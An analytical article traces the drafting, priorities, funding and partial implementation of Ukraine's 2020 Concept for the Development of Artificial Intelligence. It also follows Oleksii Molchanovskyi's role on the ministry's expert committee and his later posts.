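# Oleksii Molchanovskyi and Ukraine's 2020 Concept for the Development of Artificial Intelligence

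## Molchanovskyi, the expert committee and the drafting of the Concept

The Concept for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine is the country's first government policy document on AI. The Cabinet of Ministers approved it on 2 December 2020, by order No. 1556, and it runs to 2030. The Ministry of Digital Transformation prepared the text with help from outside specialists, including members of its Expert Advisory Committee on the Development of Artificial Intelligence.

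Oleksii Molchanovskyi of the Ukrainian Catholic University in Lviv chairs that committee today, but the entrepreneur Vitaliy Goncharuk chaired it in 2020. Neither Goncharuk's account of the drafting nor the ministry's announcements from that year mention Molchanovskyi.

### Molchanovskyi's posts

Molchanovskyi came to AI policy from teaching. According to a profile by Luke Smith in The Odessa Review, he taught for nearly a decade at the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute before moving in 2015 to Lviv, where he ran a new master's programme in data science at the Ukrainian Catholic University, a small private institution. He modelled the curriculum on those of Stanford and other leading universities, then reviewed it with executives from Lviv's IT companies. When Smith wrote, only two cohorts had graduated, and Molchanovskyi's team was waiting to hear about an Erasmus grant that would pay for a network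 of similar programmes around Ukraine.

By 2025 he was head of the university's Innovation Office, academic founder of the data science master's, co-founder of the online course platform Prometheus and head of the expert committee, according to *Who will shape the brain of Ukrainian AI*, an article in the Ukrainian technology outlet dev.ua. The article reported that the digital ministry and the telecoms company Kyivstar had also put him in charge of the scientific and technical side of a national language model, meaning its architecture, training, evaluation and security. In April 2026 he presented an assessment of Ukraine's readiness for AI by a team he had led at the consultancy PMCG. The European Commission paid for the work and UNESCO ran the project, according to PMCG's *Advancing AI Readiness for Resilient Growth in Ukraine*. Ukraine also nominated him to the expert panel that advises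 the chair of the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel's member list of July 2025 identifies him as chair of Ukraine's expert committee.

The date when Molchanovskyi took over the committee is less clear. *Vitaliy Goncharuk*, a short biography on the website that also carries the committee's papers, gives Goncharuk's term as 2019 to 2022. Molchanovskyi's term therefore began no earlier than 2022, and it began before July 2025. The ministry's page on the committee gives neither his appointment date nor any earlier membership, so it is unclear whether he was already an ordinary member in 2020.

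### The expert committee

Goncharuk founded Augmented Pixels, which makes navigation software for drones, robots and augmented-reality glasses, and worked from Palo Alto, California. He writes in *How to develop an AI Government Strategy for Emerging Country (Ukraine)*, an article on the European Commission's discussion platform Futurium, that he and a group of fellow enthusiasts started the committee in 2019 without pay. They feared that people with no practical experience of AI would otherwise take charge of the field and write a strategy nobody could carry out.

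The 2019 date comes from that article and the biography, and Goncharuk may well be the source for both. The digital ministry confirmed in May 2020 that it had created the committee but did not say when. 2019 is therefore a reliable date for the start of the initiative, though slightly less reliable for the committee's formal establishment. The biography also places the committee under the Cabinet of Ministers, but Goncharuk's signature on the article and the ministry's own page place it under the digital ministry, which is better supported.

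The committee reviews and recommends policy, but the ministry or the Cabinet decides whether to adopt it. In 2023, for example, the committee's working group on security and defence published *Regarding critical development priorities technologies of artificial intelligence* as recommendations. The ministry has given the committee a firmer role in at least one small matter, the ministry's catalogue of AI degree programmes for university applicants. According to the National Repository of Academic Texts, a state archive that republishes ministry news, a programme had to pass a check by the committee's experts to enter the catalogue. It also needed at least 40 credits of specialised courses for a bachelor's or two-year master's degree, or 30 for an eighteen-month master's.

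After the Cabinet approved the Concept, the ministry and the committee began working with Luminate, a global philanthropic organisation that committed to supporting both, as the repository reported in *Підтримка розвитку сфери штучного інтелекту* ("Support for the development of the AI field").

The present membership is public. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *AI Committee* page lists 35 people. Molchanovskyi is chairman, and Tymofiy Mylovanov, president of the Kyiv School of Economics, is co-chair. The secretary, Anastasiia Bystrytska, is a ministry official. There are four subgroups:

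- public administration, under Andrii Zablovskyi of the Swedish-Ukrainian Chamber of Commerce;
- education, under Dmytro Chumachenko of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute;
- defence and security, under the data scientist Andrii Latysh;
- regulation, under Mylovanov.

The other members include university professors, company founders, a computational linguist from Grammarly, a computer science teacher from a Lviv school, an official of the state audit body and many lawyers. Anyone can apply to join through the page.

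This list does not show who worked on the Concept. For 2020, there is only Goncharuk's description of a core team that he picked himself, based on current practical experience in AI and an international track record. The ministry used almost the same terms in May 2020, when it credited the draft to leading practitioners with proven international success. Neither Goncharuk nor the ministry named the members. The lawyers and school teachers on the list do not obviously fit those criteria, which suggests that the committee has broadened since then, though without a list from 2020 the extent is unknown. Goncharuk stayed on for a time after giving up the chair, as head of the security working group from 2022 to 2024.

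### What a concept is in Ukrainian government

In Ukraine, a concept (*kontseptsiia*) is a policy document in which the Cabinet sets out the state's goals and principles in a particular field. The Ministry for Strategic Industries describes the 2020 Concept as the document that defines the aim, principles and tasks of AI development. The duties of particular officials go in a separate action plan.

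*Про схвалення Концепції розвитку цифрової економіки та суспільства України на 2018-2020 роки* (2018), an earlier Cabinet order on the digital economy, separates a concept from its action plan. Point 1 endorses the concept, which gives the reasons for the plan. Point 2 confirms the plan, using a different verb in Ukrainian, and point 3 requires ministries to carry it out and report on progress every quarter. For AI, the Cabinet approved the Concept in December 2020 but left the plan for later, so for a time ministries had a direction but no list of tasks.

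A strategy is harder to tell apart from a concept. In March 2026 the digital ministry published a draft *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на період до 2030 року* ("Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine until 2030", here the draft 2030 Strategy). The Cabinet would approve it by the same kind of order as the Concept, so the two documents would have the same legal rank. According to the ministry's explanatory note, *Пояснювальна записка до проекту розпорядження Кабінету Міністрів України*, the new order would also repeal order No. 1556 and the action plans made under it. The documents differ mostly in structure. The draft 2030 Strategy has four strategic goals and comes with a plan for 2026–2028, the *Операційний план заходів з реалізації у 2026-2028 роках Стратегії розвитку штучного інтелекту* (2026), which lists a deadline, a responsible body and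 an indicator of completion for each measure. The Ministry of Economy would be responsible for the first measure, guidance for businesses that want to adopt AI, with a deadline of December 2027.

Goncharuk regularly calls the Concept a national AI strategy, which causes confusion with a separate document that has a better claim to that name. The Institute of Artificial Intelligence Problems, working under the education ministry and the National Academy of Sciences, produced *Національна стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні 2021-2030* (2021), a "national strategy" meant for approval by presidential decree. The date and number of the decree are blank on its title page.

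A law needs a vote in parliament and can impose duties on companies and citizens. The Concept did not go through parliament, and it left most legal questions about AI unresolved. After the draft came out in 2020, the law firm CMS found in *AI Strategies in Ukraine* that the country had no legal definition of AI, no special rules on liability for damage and no draft regulation in preparation. The Verkhovna Rada Research Service, which works for parliament, later wrote that Ukraine had only laid the "first foundation stone" of AI regulation. The OECD's policy database, in *Concept for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), nevertheless classes the Concept as a binding regulation. Both descriptions can be correct if "binding" means binding on the government's own bodies.

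### From first draft to approval

Goncharuk says the work began in 2019 and names the digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, and two ministry colleagues, Bornyakov and Ionan, as partners. He had expected the document to take two years or be blocked, but says it took ten months. That figure is roughly right, though work begun in 2019 and approved on 2 December 2020 must have taken at least eleven months.

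In his Futurium article, Goncharuk recommends keeping the first stage as secret as possible and says his team worked in "stealth mode" so that an unfriendly bureaucracy could not overwhelm it with meetings. He also advises avoiding older AI institutions that, in his view, have had no successes in thirty or forty years. The consultation at this stage must therefore have been selective. The ministry says it involved 100 industry experts. Goncharuk counts 30 internal and 200 external reviewers, apparently over the whole process, which would explain the difference. Neither names any of these people, so it is unclear whether Molchanovskyi, by then well known in data science education, was among them.

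The ministry published the draft for public discussion on 21 May 2020, according to CMS. The repository carried the announcement the next day as *Обговорення Концепції розвитку сфери штучного інтелекту в Україні* (2020). In it, the ministry says that it created an expert committee and drafted the Concept, but does not say that the committee wrote the draft. Goncharuk says instead that his core team developed the document, with the ministry as a partner. Committee members probably wrote or shaped much of the text, while the ministry owned it. No published draft shows who was responsible for which passage.

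Publishing the draft was partly a tactic. Goncharuk writes that once it was out, officials who might have stalled it had little choice but to join the discussion on the drafters' terms. The repository's *Концепція розвитку сфери штучного інтелекту в Україні* (2020) reports that by 15 October 2020 the text had passed public discussion and the central executive bodies concerned had agreed to it. The notice names only the digital ministry. The details of this stage again come from Goncharuk, who writes that three people from each of 24 ministries reviewed the text over several months.

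The ministry seems to have lowered its expectations a little between the two announcements. In May it spoke of Ukraine entering the world's top ten in AI development. In October it forecast a rise of 10 to 20 places. The October notice listed Ukraine as 57th in the Government AI Readiness Index, which ranks countries by how prepared their governments are to use AI in public services, so even a rise of 20 places would have brought it only to 37th.

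The Cabinet approved the Concept on 2 December 2020. Fedorov presented it, and Ukrinform, in *Ukraine approves artificial intelligence development plan until 2030*, quotes him on the need for a strategy that would be clear to both the state and the private sector. Rubryka's *Government approves Concept for Development of Artificial Intelligence by 2030* (2020), citing RBC-Ukraine, reported that the text still had to be revised, so the version ministers approved may differ from the one the government later published. Citing the explanatory note, Rubryka also reported that priority measures for 2021–2023 would need 14.39 million hryvnias from the state budget.

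At the same meeting the Cabinet told the digital ministry to prepare an action plan within three months, by early March 2021. In Ukrinform's report, the instruction went only to the ministry. Goncharuk still spoke publicly as head of the expert committee after the approval. He wrote on Futurium that adoption did not yet mean implementation, and he conceded in a column for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that it was not yet clear whether the plans would work.

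### Four kinds of evidence

Tracing one person's influence on a document like this means keeping apart four kinds of evidence that are easy to run together.

Official texts, such as the Cabinet order and the ministry's notices, are the best evidence of what the government adopted and when, but they don't reliably show who wrote it, because a ministry takes formal responsibility for everything its advisers contribute. The OECD's entry likewise lists only the digital ministry.

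Committee papers show what the committee or one of its working groups recommended, not what the chairman argued. Molchanovskyi may already have been chairman when the security and defence paper came out in August 2023, but Goncharuk headed the security working group at the time, so it would probably be wrong to read the paper as Molchanovskyi's programme.

The evidence for Molchanovskyi's own priorities has to come from his interviews, articles and talks, which show what he thought at the time. A view he voiced in 2024 may not be one he pressed for in 2020, and his views could match the Concept without either having produced the other. He also advises the digital ministry and helps lead its language model project, so when he praises or criticises Ukrainian AI policy, he is partly judging work he has contributed to.

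Records of results, such as adopted plans, new laws, working services and positions in rankings, can show whether a measure was carried out, but they seldom show why. A ministry may carry out a measure in the Concept because the document called for it, because a foreign partner paid for it, or because the ministry already planned to do it.

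## The priorities: what the Concept says and what Molchanovskyi argued for

The priorities in the Concept are the government's, and there is no sound basis for crediting any of them to Molchanovskyi. The fullest summary of the text is in the economist H. O. Androshchuk's *Політика і стратегії розвитку штучного інтелекту в країнах світу* ("AI development policy and strategies around the world", 2023), and there are shorter ones by the Verkhovna Rada Research Service and the OECD's policy database. None of these summaries attributes a priority to him. He may well have argued for some of them in interviews or talks, so the lack of attribution is weak evidence about his views in 2020. His work in education and the way the committee now divides its tasks offer some indirect clues.

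### Definition, aim and fields

The Concept defines AI as an organised set of information technologies that makes it possible to carry out complex tasks. These technologies use scientific research methods and algorithms to process information that they receive or create themselves as they work. They can also build and use their own knowledge bases, decision-making models and algorithms, and determine how to complete the tasks they are given. The Verkhovna Rada Research Service cites the Concept for this definition and, in an earlier note, called it the first official definition of the term in Ukraine.

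The definition is broad, but a strict reading excludes programs that follow a fixed list of hand-written rules, because they cannot build a knowledge base or decision model of their own. A spam filter that learns from examples would probably count as AI. The definition covers what the technology can do but not its effects on people. That was adequate for a policy document, but it would give little help to a regulator deciding which systems need supervision.

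The stated aim is to make Ukraine more competitive by using AI in every area of national importance. Androshchuk lists eight priority fields:

- education and human capital;
- science and innovation;
- economy and business;
- cybersecurity;
- defence and security;
- public administration;
- legal regulation;
- justice.

The research service lists only five areas, leaving out science, legal regulation and justice. On the day of the approval, Rubryka listed the same five, plus "other spheres", as areas where the government wanted to introduce AI. The shorter list therefore probably comes from a passage about where to use AI, and the longer one from a passage about state policy as a whole. Neither list has a separate entry for protection against information attacks, which Androshchuk includes among the expected results, but it may fall under cybersecurity.

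Some of the Concept's tasks apply across these fields. The government wanted developers to have access to databases and electronic registers so that they could use the information in new goods and services. It also wanted Ukraine to take part in international work on AI strategies, regulation and standards, gain a significant share of the world market, and hold leading positions in international rankings. Rubryka names two of these rankings, the AI Readiness Index of the consultancy Oxford Insights and Stanford University's AI Index.

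### Education, science and the university laboratories

In education, the Concept calls for better professional training so that the AI industry has enough qualified people. The government expected a large increase in specialists, including researchers and university teachers, and wanted the general population to learn to use AI competently. These tasks imply a shortage of skilled people, but Androshchuk's summary doesn't estimate its size or give a target for the number of graduates.

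Molchanovskyi was already training such specialists on his data science master's programme in Lviv, so he probably agreed with the Concept on this point. But his teaching is only indirect evidence of his views, and it began years before the Concept existed.

For science, the Concept sets the task of spreading AI research and raising its quality. The expected result is a leading position for Ukraine in the world's AI research. The Concept is less clear about how the country would get there. Androshchuk complains that it describes the obstacles to AI development without listing specific proposals for removing them.

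On 25 June 2020, before the Cabinet approved the Concept, the committee and the education ministry presented the committee's one specific proposal, a plan for AI research laboratories at Ukrainian universities, with support from business. According to the National Repository of Academic Texts, they presented it to university representatives and IT companies, and the event was the first stage of a longer initiative.

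The next planned step was a standard package of contracts between universities and companies, setting out how to create a laboratory. A company that wants to fund research at a university normally has to negotiate who owns the results, what researchers may publish and who pays for equipment. The legal work of starting from scratch at each university can be enough to deter it. The organisers expected standard contracts to make it much faster and simpler for leading foreign companies to work with Ukrainian universities, and to bring investment into Ukrainian AI.

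After that, the organisers planned a series of events at which universities would show that they could host a laboratory. Companies would then invest in the project they thought best, which left the choice of research largely to them. This suited Ukraine, where the government had little money for science and IT companies had plenty of foreign clients. But research with no obvious commercial use would probably struggle to find a sponsor, as would universities far from the main IT centres.

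The repository's notice says that the Ukrainian Catholic University had already carried out the project. It gives no sponsor, budget or research topic for the AI laboratory there, so it is hard to judge how good a model the laboratory was. The notice doesn't name Molchanovskyi. He worked at the same small university, so he probably had something to do with the laboratory, but the notice does not show that he founded it or proposed it as a model for others.

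The digital ministry's membership page now lists three committee members with posts at the university: Molchanovskyi; Tatiana Zakharchenko, who heads the bachelor's programme in computer science; and Oleksandr Romanko, a professor who also teaches in Toronto. The committee has a subgroup for education but none for science, though the education subgroup may cover both, as the laboratories proposal did.

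### The rival strategy from the Institute of Artificial Intelligence Problems

Anatolii Shevchenko, who wanted a different kind of document, heads the project behind the competing national strategy from the Institute of Artificial Intelligence Problems, first drafted in 2021. The Institute's journal published a revised draft for 2022–2030 as Shevchenko, Bilokobylsky and Vakulenko (2022), *Regarding the Draft Strategy Development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine (2022–2030)*. The Ukrainian version, *Щодо проєкту стратегії розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на 2022–2030 рр* (2022), fills 83 pages of the same issue.

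The disagreement was about where progress in AI comes from. *Штучний інтелект: український вимір* ("Artificial intelligence: the Ukrainian dimension"), a 2022 article in the magazine *Svitohliad*, argues that AI should rest mainly on the results of fundamental research, because improving existing information technologies is unlikely to produce a breakthrough. Anyone who accepts this argument will think the Concept's focus was wrong from the start, because it defines AI as a set of information technologies.

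Androshchuk, who supports the Institute's draft, says its central task is to bring scientists together to create a "machine of a new generation", which he says the Concept did not and could not provide for. The Institute also treated the strategy itself as research, and registered a report on it with the state in March 2023. The report, the Institute of Artificial Intelligence Problems' *Creation of strategy for the development of artificial intelligence in Ukraine* (2023), lists theories, strategies, concepts and action plans among its objects of study.

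The two documents were less opposed than this suggests. According to Androshchuk, the Institute's draft took into account the Concept, NATO's 2021 AI strategy and the strategies of various countries. The Institute was also interested in practical uses. Its 2021 version begins with a chapter called "Paradigm", but its list of abbreviations includes drones, decision-support systems and the Russian Federation, which suggests that it covered military uses too. Kondratenko, Kondratenko and colleagues, including Shevchenko, continued the argument for an international audience in *Towards Implementing the Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Development*.

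The main differences were over who would do the work and who would choose it. The Institute wanted a national scientific programme with one large goal. The Concept spread its tasks over eight fields, and the committee's laboratories would have let companies pick the projects. The Institute had an interest in the outcome, since a strategy built on fundamental research would have given state research bodies like itself a leading role. The committee had interests too. According to the National Repository of Academic Texts, its members came from business, Ukrainian and foreign IT companies, and medicine when the digital ministry formed it in early 2020.

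The closest thing to a reply from the committee's side is Goncharuk's advice to avoid older AI institutions. Goncharuk was judging the institutions, and did not refer to Shevchenko's draft or answer the argument about fundamental research. Still, the advice helps explain why the two groups did not write a joint document. No current committee member lists the Institute as an affiliation. The only one who lists a post at the National Academy of Sciences is Maxim Surzhynsky, who works at its law institute.

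Events since 2022 have supported the Concept's side on the narrow question of breakthroughs. The large language models that spread around the world came mostly from training a known type of neural network on far more data with far more computing power. Shevchenko could fairly answer that this type of network itself came from research, and that Ukraine could never have afforded the computing power. But a national programme to build a new kind of machine would also have needed a lot of money, so the second point counts against his own plan too.

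### The economy

According to Ukrinform, the government made an economic case for the Concept at its approval, arguing that Ukraine had more AI development companies than any other country in Eastern Europe, with almost 150 experienced suppliers at the start of 2020. A later notice from UkrINTEI, the state institute that runs the repository, called Ukraine only "one of the leaders" in the region by this measure. Androshchuk, using data from LinkedIn, counts more than 2,000 institutions and software companies that specialise in AI. Growth alone cannot explain the gap, so the two counts must use very different definitions of an AI company.

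The drafters saw the problem as a lack of laws, according to the explanatory note quoted by Rubryka. They argued that without these laws, Ukrainian scientists and companies could not play an active part in the world market, which they put at 156.5 billion dollars in 2020, 12.3% more than the year before. Such estimates are not very reliable. Androshchuk cites a forecast of 30 billion dollars for 2024, less than a fifth of the drafters' figure for 2020.

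The drafters' own figures also make it hard to believe that the lack of a clear legal framework was keeping Ukrainian companies out of the market. Almost 150 suppliers had grown up without any special AI law, many presumably by selling abroad, where the customers' rules mattered more than Ukraine's. A clear framework might still have helped with investment and access to state data.

The Concept has the economic goals of selling more Ukrainian AI abroad and getting ordinary Ukrainian businesses to use AI. The government expected AI to cut these businesses' costs, raise their profits and make their workers more productive through automation. The two goals need different policies. A country can do well at exporting AI but badly at getting its own businesses to use it if its best engineers work mainly for foreign clients.

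Androshchuk's main objection is that the Concept offers private companies no incentive to do either. He accepts that Ukraine could not match the spending of rich countries, and recommends lower taxes, a more liberal economy and effective AI legislation to make it more profitable for companies to operate in Ukraine than elsewhere. This criticism seems fair, since the government had so little to spend that the terms it offered companies were one of its few tools.

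Molchanovskyi's habit of consulting IT executives about his curriculum fits the Concept's friendliness to business, but it doesn't show whether he thought exports or domestic use should come first. The committee now has no subgroup for the economy.

### Defence

Defence was a priority from the beginning. The May 2020 draft paired it with cybersecurity, according to UkrINTEI's notice of the public discussion (2020). CMS, whose guide covers that draft, found a brief statement that using AI in both areas needed special attention and regulation.

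Judging by the published summaries, the approved text said little more about defence. It listed defence among the areas where Ukraine should introduce AI, and justified the whole group by long-term competitiveness on the international market, an odd reason for a country that had been at war in its east since 2014. Androshchuk's list of expected results has entries for cybersecurity and for information attacks, where AI would help identify dangerous material and trace its author and origin, but no separate entry for the armed forces.

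The committee now gives defence much more attention than those summaries suggest the Concept did. It has a subgroup for defence and security, whose head works on AI in the non-profit defence sector, and a working group published defence recommendations in 2023. Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 is enough to explain the change, so the committee's wartime interests don't show that the Concept shared them or that Molchanovskyi was pressing for military AI in 2020.

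### Public administration

In public administration, the Concept aims to improve officials' decisions and administrative services for citizens and businesses. It also predicts that AI will reduce corruption. Androshchuk's summary doesn't explain how, but the usual argument is that an official with less discretion over permits or payments has fewer opportunities to take bribes. This argument holds only if someone can check the software, because a biased or badly designed system can make unfair decisions on a larger scale than any single official.

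This field depends heavily on the Concept's task of opening up databases and electronic registers. An AI system that helps process applications needs accurate records, and companies need some access to those records before they can start building such a system. The same task creates the greatest privacy problem in the Concept, because state registers hold information that people had to give to the government.

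Public administration was also the field most closely connected to the Government AI Readiness Index, the ranking of public-service readiness that the digital ministry wanted to climb. The ministry therefore had a reason to favour this field independent of any adviser. The committee has a subgroup for public administration, but the membership page doesn't include the subgroup's recommendations or its chairman's views.

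### Ethics, law and risk

The Concept treats law as both a field of its own and a condition for everything else. Its legal tasks include better protecting the rights and lawful interests of people and organisations, and bringing Ukrainian law on AI into line with international legal acts. The research service notes that the Concept also refers to Ukraine's membership of the Council of Europe's special committee on AI and to the OECD's recommendation on AI, a set of non-binding principles for trustworthy systems that Ukraine joined in October 2019.

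The May 2020 draft provided for a code of ethics for the use of AI. CMS reported that the code would draw on European experience and that the draft also set out a general duty to respect confidentiality and privacy. Such a code can guide developers, but it doesn't give people a right to an explanation or compensation when an algorithm wrongly refuses them a service.

Many legal questions were unresolved when the draft appeared. CMS found no developed approach in Ukraine to the safety of AI products, human oversight, or the effects of AI on workers and consumers. It concluded that an AI system could not be liable for damage, because it has no legal capacity, and that Ukrainian law did not protect works created by AI. The approved Concept also left these points open. The OECD's summary, which Ukraine's contact point supplied, lists the absence of a legal and ethical framework as one of the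 problems the Concept was meant to address.

The dangers the Concept addresses are mostly dangers to the state's information systems. Rubryka's list of its aims includes protecting Ukraine's information space from unauthorised interference and keeping telecommunications systems safe. The Concept says much less about harm that AI systems might do to the people they are used on. The European Commission's proposed AI Act, published only four months later in April 2021, was more specific. According to the research service, it divided AI systems into four levels of risk, banned some uses outright and set fines for companies of up to 30 million euros or 6% of worldwide turnover.

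It would be unfair to expect rules of that kind in a policy document from 2020, and the Concept could not have imposed fines in any case. But it could have named the uses of AI that worried the government most. The research service places Ukraine in the weakest of three groups of countries, where AI strategies are formal documents with only basic goals. Austria, Spain and Switzerland are in the same group.

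The digital ministry returned to the question in June 2024 with *Біла книга з регулювання ШІ в Україні* ("White Paper on AI regulation in Ukraine"), a consultation paper proposing an approach to regulation. Gordiy Rumyantsev, a lawyer who now sits on the committee, was responsible for it. The paper credits him, not the committee, so it is no better a guide to Molchanovskyi's opinions than the Concept.

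### The money

The only sum connected with the Concept is the explanatory note's estimate of 14.39 million hryvnias for 2021–2023. This is an estimate of need, not an allocation, although Androshchuk writes that the government "provided for" about 14 million. Spread evenly, it comes to about 4.8 million hryvnias a year for eight fields, with nothing specified for the seven years after 2023.

Androshchuk converts the total to $500,000 and compares it with $1 billion of investment in the United States. He says that such investments differ by a factor of hundreds, though his figures differ by a factor of 2,000. He gives this gap as one of two reasons why the Concept would not help AI develop in Ukraine. The other is the lack of incentives and concrete actions.

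His article also contains evidence that softens the criticism, since small sums like Ukraine's and vague plans were common. In the international comparison he cites, public spending on AI was below a million dollars in Estonia, Lithuania, Greece, Portugal and even Australia. He also reports a Brookings Institution study of 34 national AI strategies, most of which left out important details about funding. Many did not specify who was responsible for carrying them out, by when, or how to measure success.

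With half a million dollars over three years, the Concept could pay for drafting rules, running consultations and perhaps a few pilot projects, but not for a leading position in world research or the machine that Shevchenko wanted to build. The laboratories proposal makes more sense given this limit, since it relied on companies for money that the state did not have.

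## What was carried out, and how Molchanovskyi has judged it

The government carried out only part of the Concept. By 2026 Ukraine had AI assistants in its public services, AI in regular military use and voluntary rules for companies, but it had no AI law and few businesses used AI. It is unclear how much of this the Concept caused, partly because the OECD's summaries of the two action plans describe aims and hardly mention results. Molchanovskyi does not seem to have published any judgement of how well the government carried out the Concept.

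### The two action plans

The first action plan covered 2021–2024. The OECD policy database's entry, *Action Plan for the Implementation of the Concept* (2025), lists the Secretariat of the Cabinet of Ministers as the responsible body, marks the plan as complete, and gives 2020 as the starting year. Goncharuk also wrote later, in Futurium's *The War in Ukraine and AI Regulation*, that the Cabinet approved the plan along with the Concept in December 2020. That is probably a mistake, because Ukrinform reported at the time that the Cabinet had only told the digital ministry to write a plan.

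The plan's fields included research, medicine, the economy, cybersecurity and public administration. Medicine is surprising because it is not among the eight priority fields in Androshchuk's summary of the Concept. The only specific effect in the entry is support for AI research to protect the rights of people who had served prison sentences, which is also surprising.

The entry doesn't make clear whether "complete" means that ministries carried out every measure or only that the four years ended, because it gives no deadlines, indicators, budget or number of measures. Ukraine's own contact point submitted the entry in October 2025, so it is not an outside check. Synced's *Ukraine Approves Concept for the Development of AI* (2020) described an estimated 14.39 million hryvnias as money the government planned to allocate, but the estimate ran only to 2023, a year before the plan ended.

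The digital ministry is responsible for the second plan, which covers 2025–2026. According to the OECD's entry, *Action Plan for the Implementation of the Concept* for 2025–2026 (2025), the plan deals with higher education, cybersecurity, public administration, regulation and national defence. Medicine is no longer included, and the ministry has added defence and the drafting of a national AI law. Most of the planned products are documents, such as legal acts, recommendations, standards and educational programmes, which a ministry can produce on a small budget. The entry has the same gaps as the OECD's entry on the first plan.

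The stated reason for the second plan was poor coordination between policies and the lack of a comprehensive approach to AI in the main sectors. The Concept and four years of the first plan should have reduced these problems, so the first plan probably did little to improve coordination.

### Five tasks and their results

The table follows one task from each of five fields. The OECD's entries have no deadlines or indicators for individual measures, so the deadline shown is the last year of the relevant plan, programme or Concept.

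| Field | Task | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Teach the general population to use AI competently (Concept) | 2030 | The state's digital education portal offers 25 educational materials on AI |
| Science | Support AI research (both action plans) | 2026 | The digital ministry issued guidance on using AI in research in October 2026 |
| Economy | Get ordinary businesses to use AI (Concept), through a state programme for priority sectors | 2026 | The Cabinet approved an outline of the programme in April 2024, but the programme itself was still a draft later |
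| Defence | Ensure the safe use of AI in defence (second plan) | 2026 | The defence ministry has an AI centre and the army uses AI, but full integration may be years away |
| Public administration | Use AI to analyse and model public administration (both action plans) | 2026 | The digital ministry launched AI assistants for citizens in 2025 and 2026 |

Few of these results match their tasks closely. In public administration, the plans were meant to help the government understand its own work, while the assistants on Diia, the state's portal and app for public services, answer citizens. According to Sud.ua's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030*, more than 350,000 people used the assistant that appeared on the portal in autumn 2025, and about three million used the agent added to the app in May 2026. Diia's app has 24 million users, so about one in eight had used the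 agent. These are the ministry's own figures, and they don't show whether officials now make better decisions or take fewer bribes, which were the Concept's aims.

The education figures come from the English version of the Ministry of Digital Transformation's draft 2030 strategy, *Strategy for the development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*. The Diia.Osvita portal has 3.1 million registered users, but that number covers all its courses. The draft also reports that 42% of adults used AI tools in 2025 and that 70% of children aged 10 to 17 had tried them. Many of these people probably started with a commercial chatbot and never saw a government course.

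Schools have had more direct attention. By August 2026 almost 4,500 of them used Mriia, a state app that can draft a timetable in about two hours. This used to take administrators more than a week. At a meeting of parliament's digital transformation committee that month, members asked how the ministry protected children's data. According to the transcript, officials answered that the AI receives only depersonalised data and that a separate internal system links the results back to each child. They could not say where the app stores those records, and promised a separate session on it.

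The science result is the weakest match. The ministry's guidance explains how researchers can use AI without breaching academic integrity, and rules out listing an AI system as a co-author. This is useful, but it does not fund AI research, and the draft 2030 Strategy lists underinvestment in research and development among Ukraine's main weaknesses.

Businesses have made the least progress. Only 4.6% of enterprises reported using any AI capability in 2025, according to the State Statistics Service figures in the draft. Interfax-Ukraine's *Govt approves concept of state program on use of AI* (2024) reported that the Cabinet had told the Ministry for Strategic Industries to draw up the programme for priority sectors. The programme was due to run only until 2026, but the ministry's explanatory note, apparently from 2025, accompanied a resolution that the Cabinet had yet to adopt, so much of that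 period had passed before the programme could begin.

### The war and the committee

The full-scale invasion of February 2022 interrupted the committee's policy work. Asked whether it was still making policy, Goncharuk answered in his Futurium article, "Certainly not." Some members were in the front-line trenches. The article shows one of them in uniform, the lawyer Serhiy Yarmolenko, who had joined in 2020. Others volunteered, worked for the authorities or advised the military on modern technology, including AI.

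The article also helps explain why the Concept said so little about defence. Goncharuk writes that the drafters removed many passages on defence and cybersecurity because they wanted a text that nobody in the public discussion would complain about. He came to think this was a mistake and that they should have written for both peacetime and wartime. His explanation is plausible, though he was judging his own document with hindsight.

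Molchanovskyi offers weaker evidence for his claim that many of the people who delayed the Concept with objections about ethics and human rights were Russian agents. He says they took openly pro-Russian positions after the invasion, but he doesn't name any of them.

Goncharuk also argues that small countries need special rules for wartime, because private companies and volunteers built most of Ukraine's military AI after the invasion, often without following privacy requirements. If he is right about who built it, the Concept contributed little to what is now the country's most advanced use of AI. The draft 2030 Strategy calls defence the most mature field and dates the new methods from 2022, which also suggests that the war was the main cause.

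By August 2023 the committee was making recommendations again. The working group on security and defence cited the Concept as a basis for its paper and asked for public and private investment, over one to three years, in these areas:

- drones and other uncrewed systems;
- countering disinformation;
- military logistics;
- finding and clearing mines;
- cybersecurity and secure communications.

The group also wanted simpler imports of components, easier testing of new products and common standards for sharing data. It set no budget in the paper, but warned that Russia had announced more than a billion dollars of investment in AI. The group thought that without similar sums, Ukraine would find it very hard to compete in military AI within two or three years.

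The working group's list has fifteen names, including Molchanovskyi's university colleague Oleksandr Romanko but not Molchanovskyi himself.

Companies and volunteers were already building such systems, so the recommendations probably did not start much of the work they describe. In April 2026 Danylo Tsvok, head of the defence ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press (2026) that AI was already helping Ukraine hold territory and reducing the risks to its soldiers. The Associated Press also reported that full integration of AI across the battlefield could be several years away.

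### From Luminate to the White Paper

The committee's civilian work after the Concept began with its philanthropic backer, Luminate. The repository's notice mentions plans to open AI laboratories in different regions and to bring AI into the justice system. The laboratories would have extended an earlier proposal for university laboratories. The notice gives no budget, locations or opening dates, so it is evidence only of an intention. A September 2025 survey by the company Active Group, cited in the draft 2030 Strategy, found strong public opposition to AI in the courts.

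The committee had a clearer part in the ministry's 2023 roadmap for regulating AI. According to TechUkraine's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*, businesspeople, scientists and teachers from the committee helped develop it, and the organisers held a strategy session with Ukrainian AI companies on the committee's initiative. Under the roadmap, companies would first get tools to prepare for regulation, and a law modelled on the EU's AI Act would follow.

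The White Paper of June 2024 set out these tools in detail. American and British aid programmes supported the work, according to its opening page. *White Paper on AI Regulation in Ukraine 2024* (2024), the English text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, explains how the main tools would fit together. A company would first answer a set of questions that rates its product's effect on human rights as low, medium or high. Companies whose products were rated medium or high could apply for a regulatory sandbox, where developers test products against future rules under state supervision. The state could not afford to take every product, so other companies would get recommendations and some free legal help.

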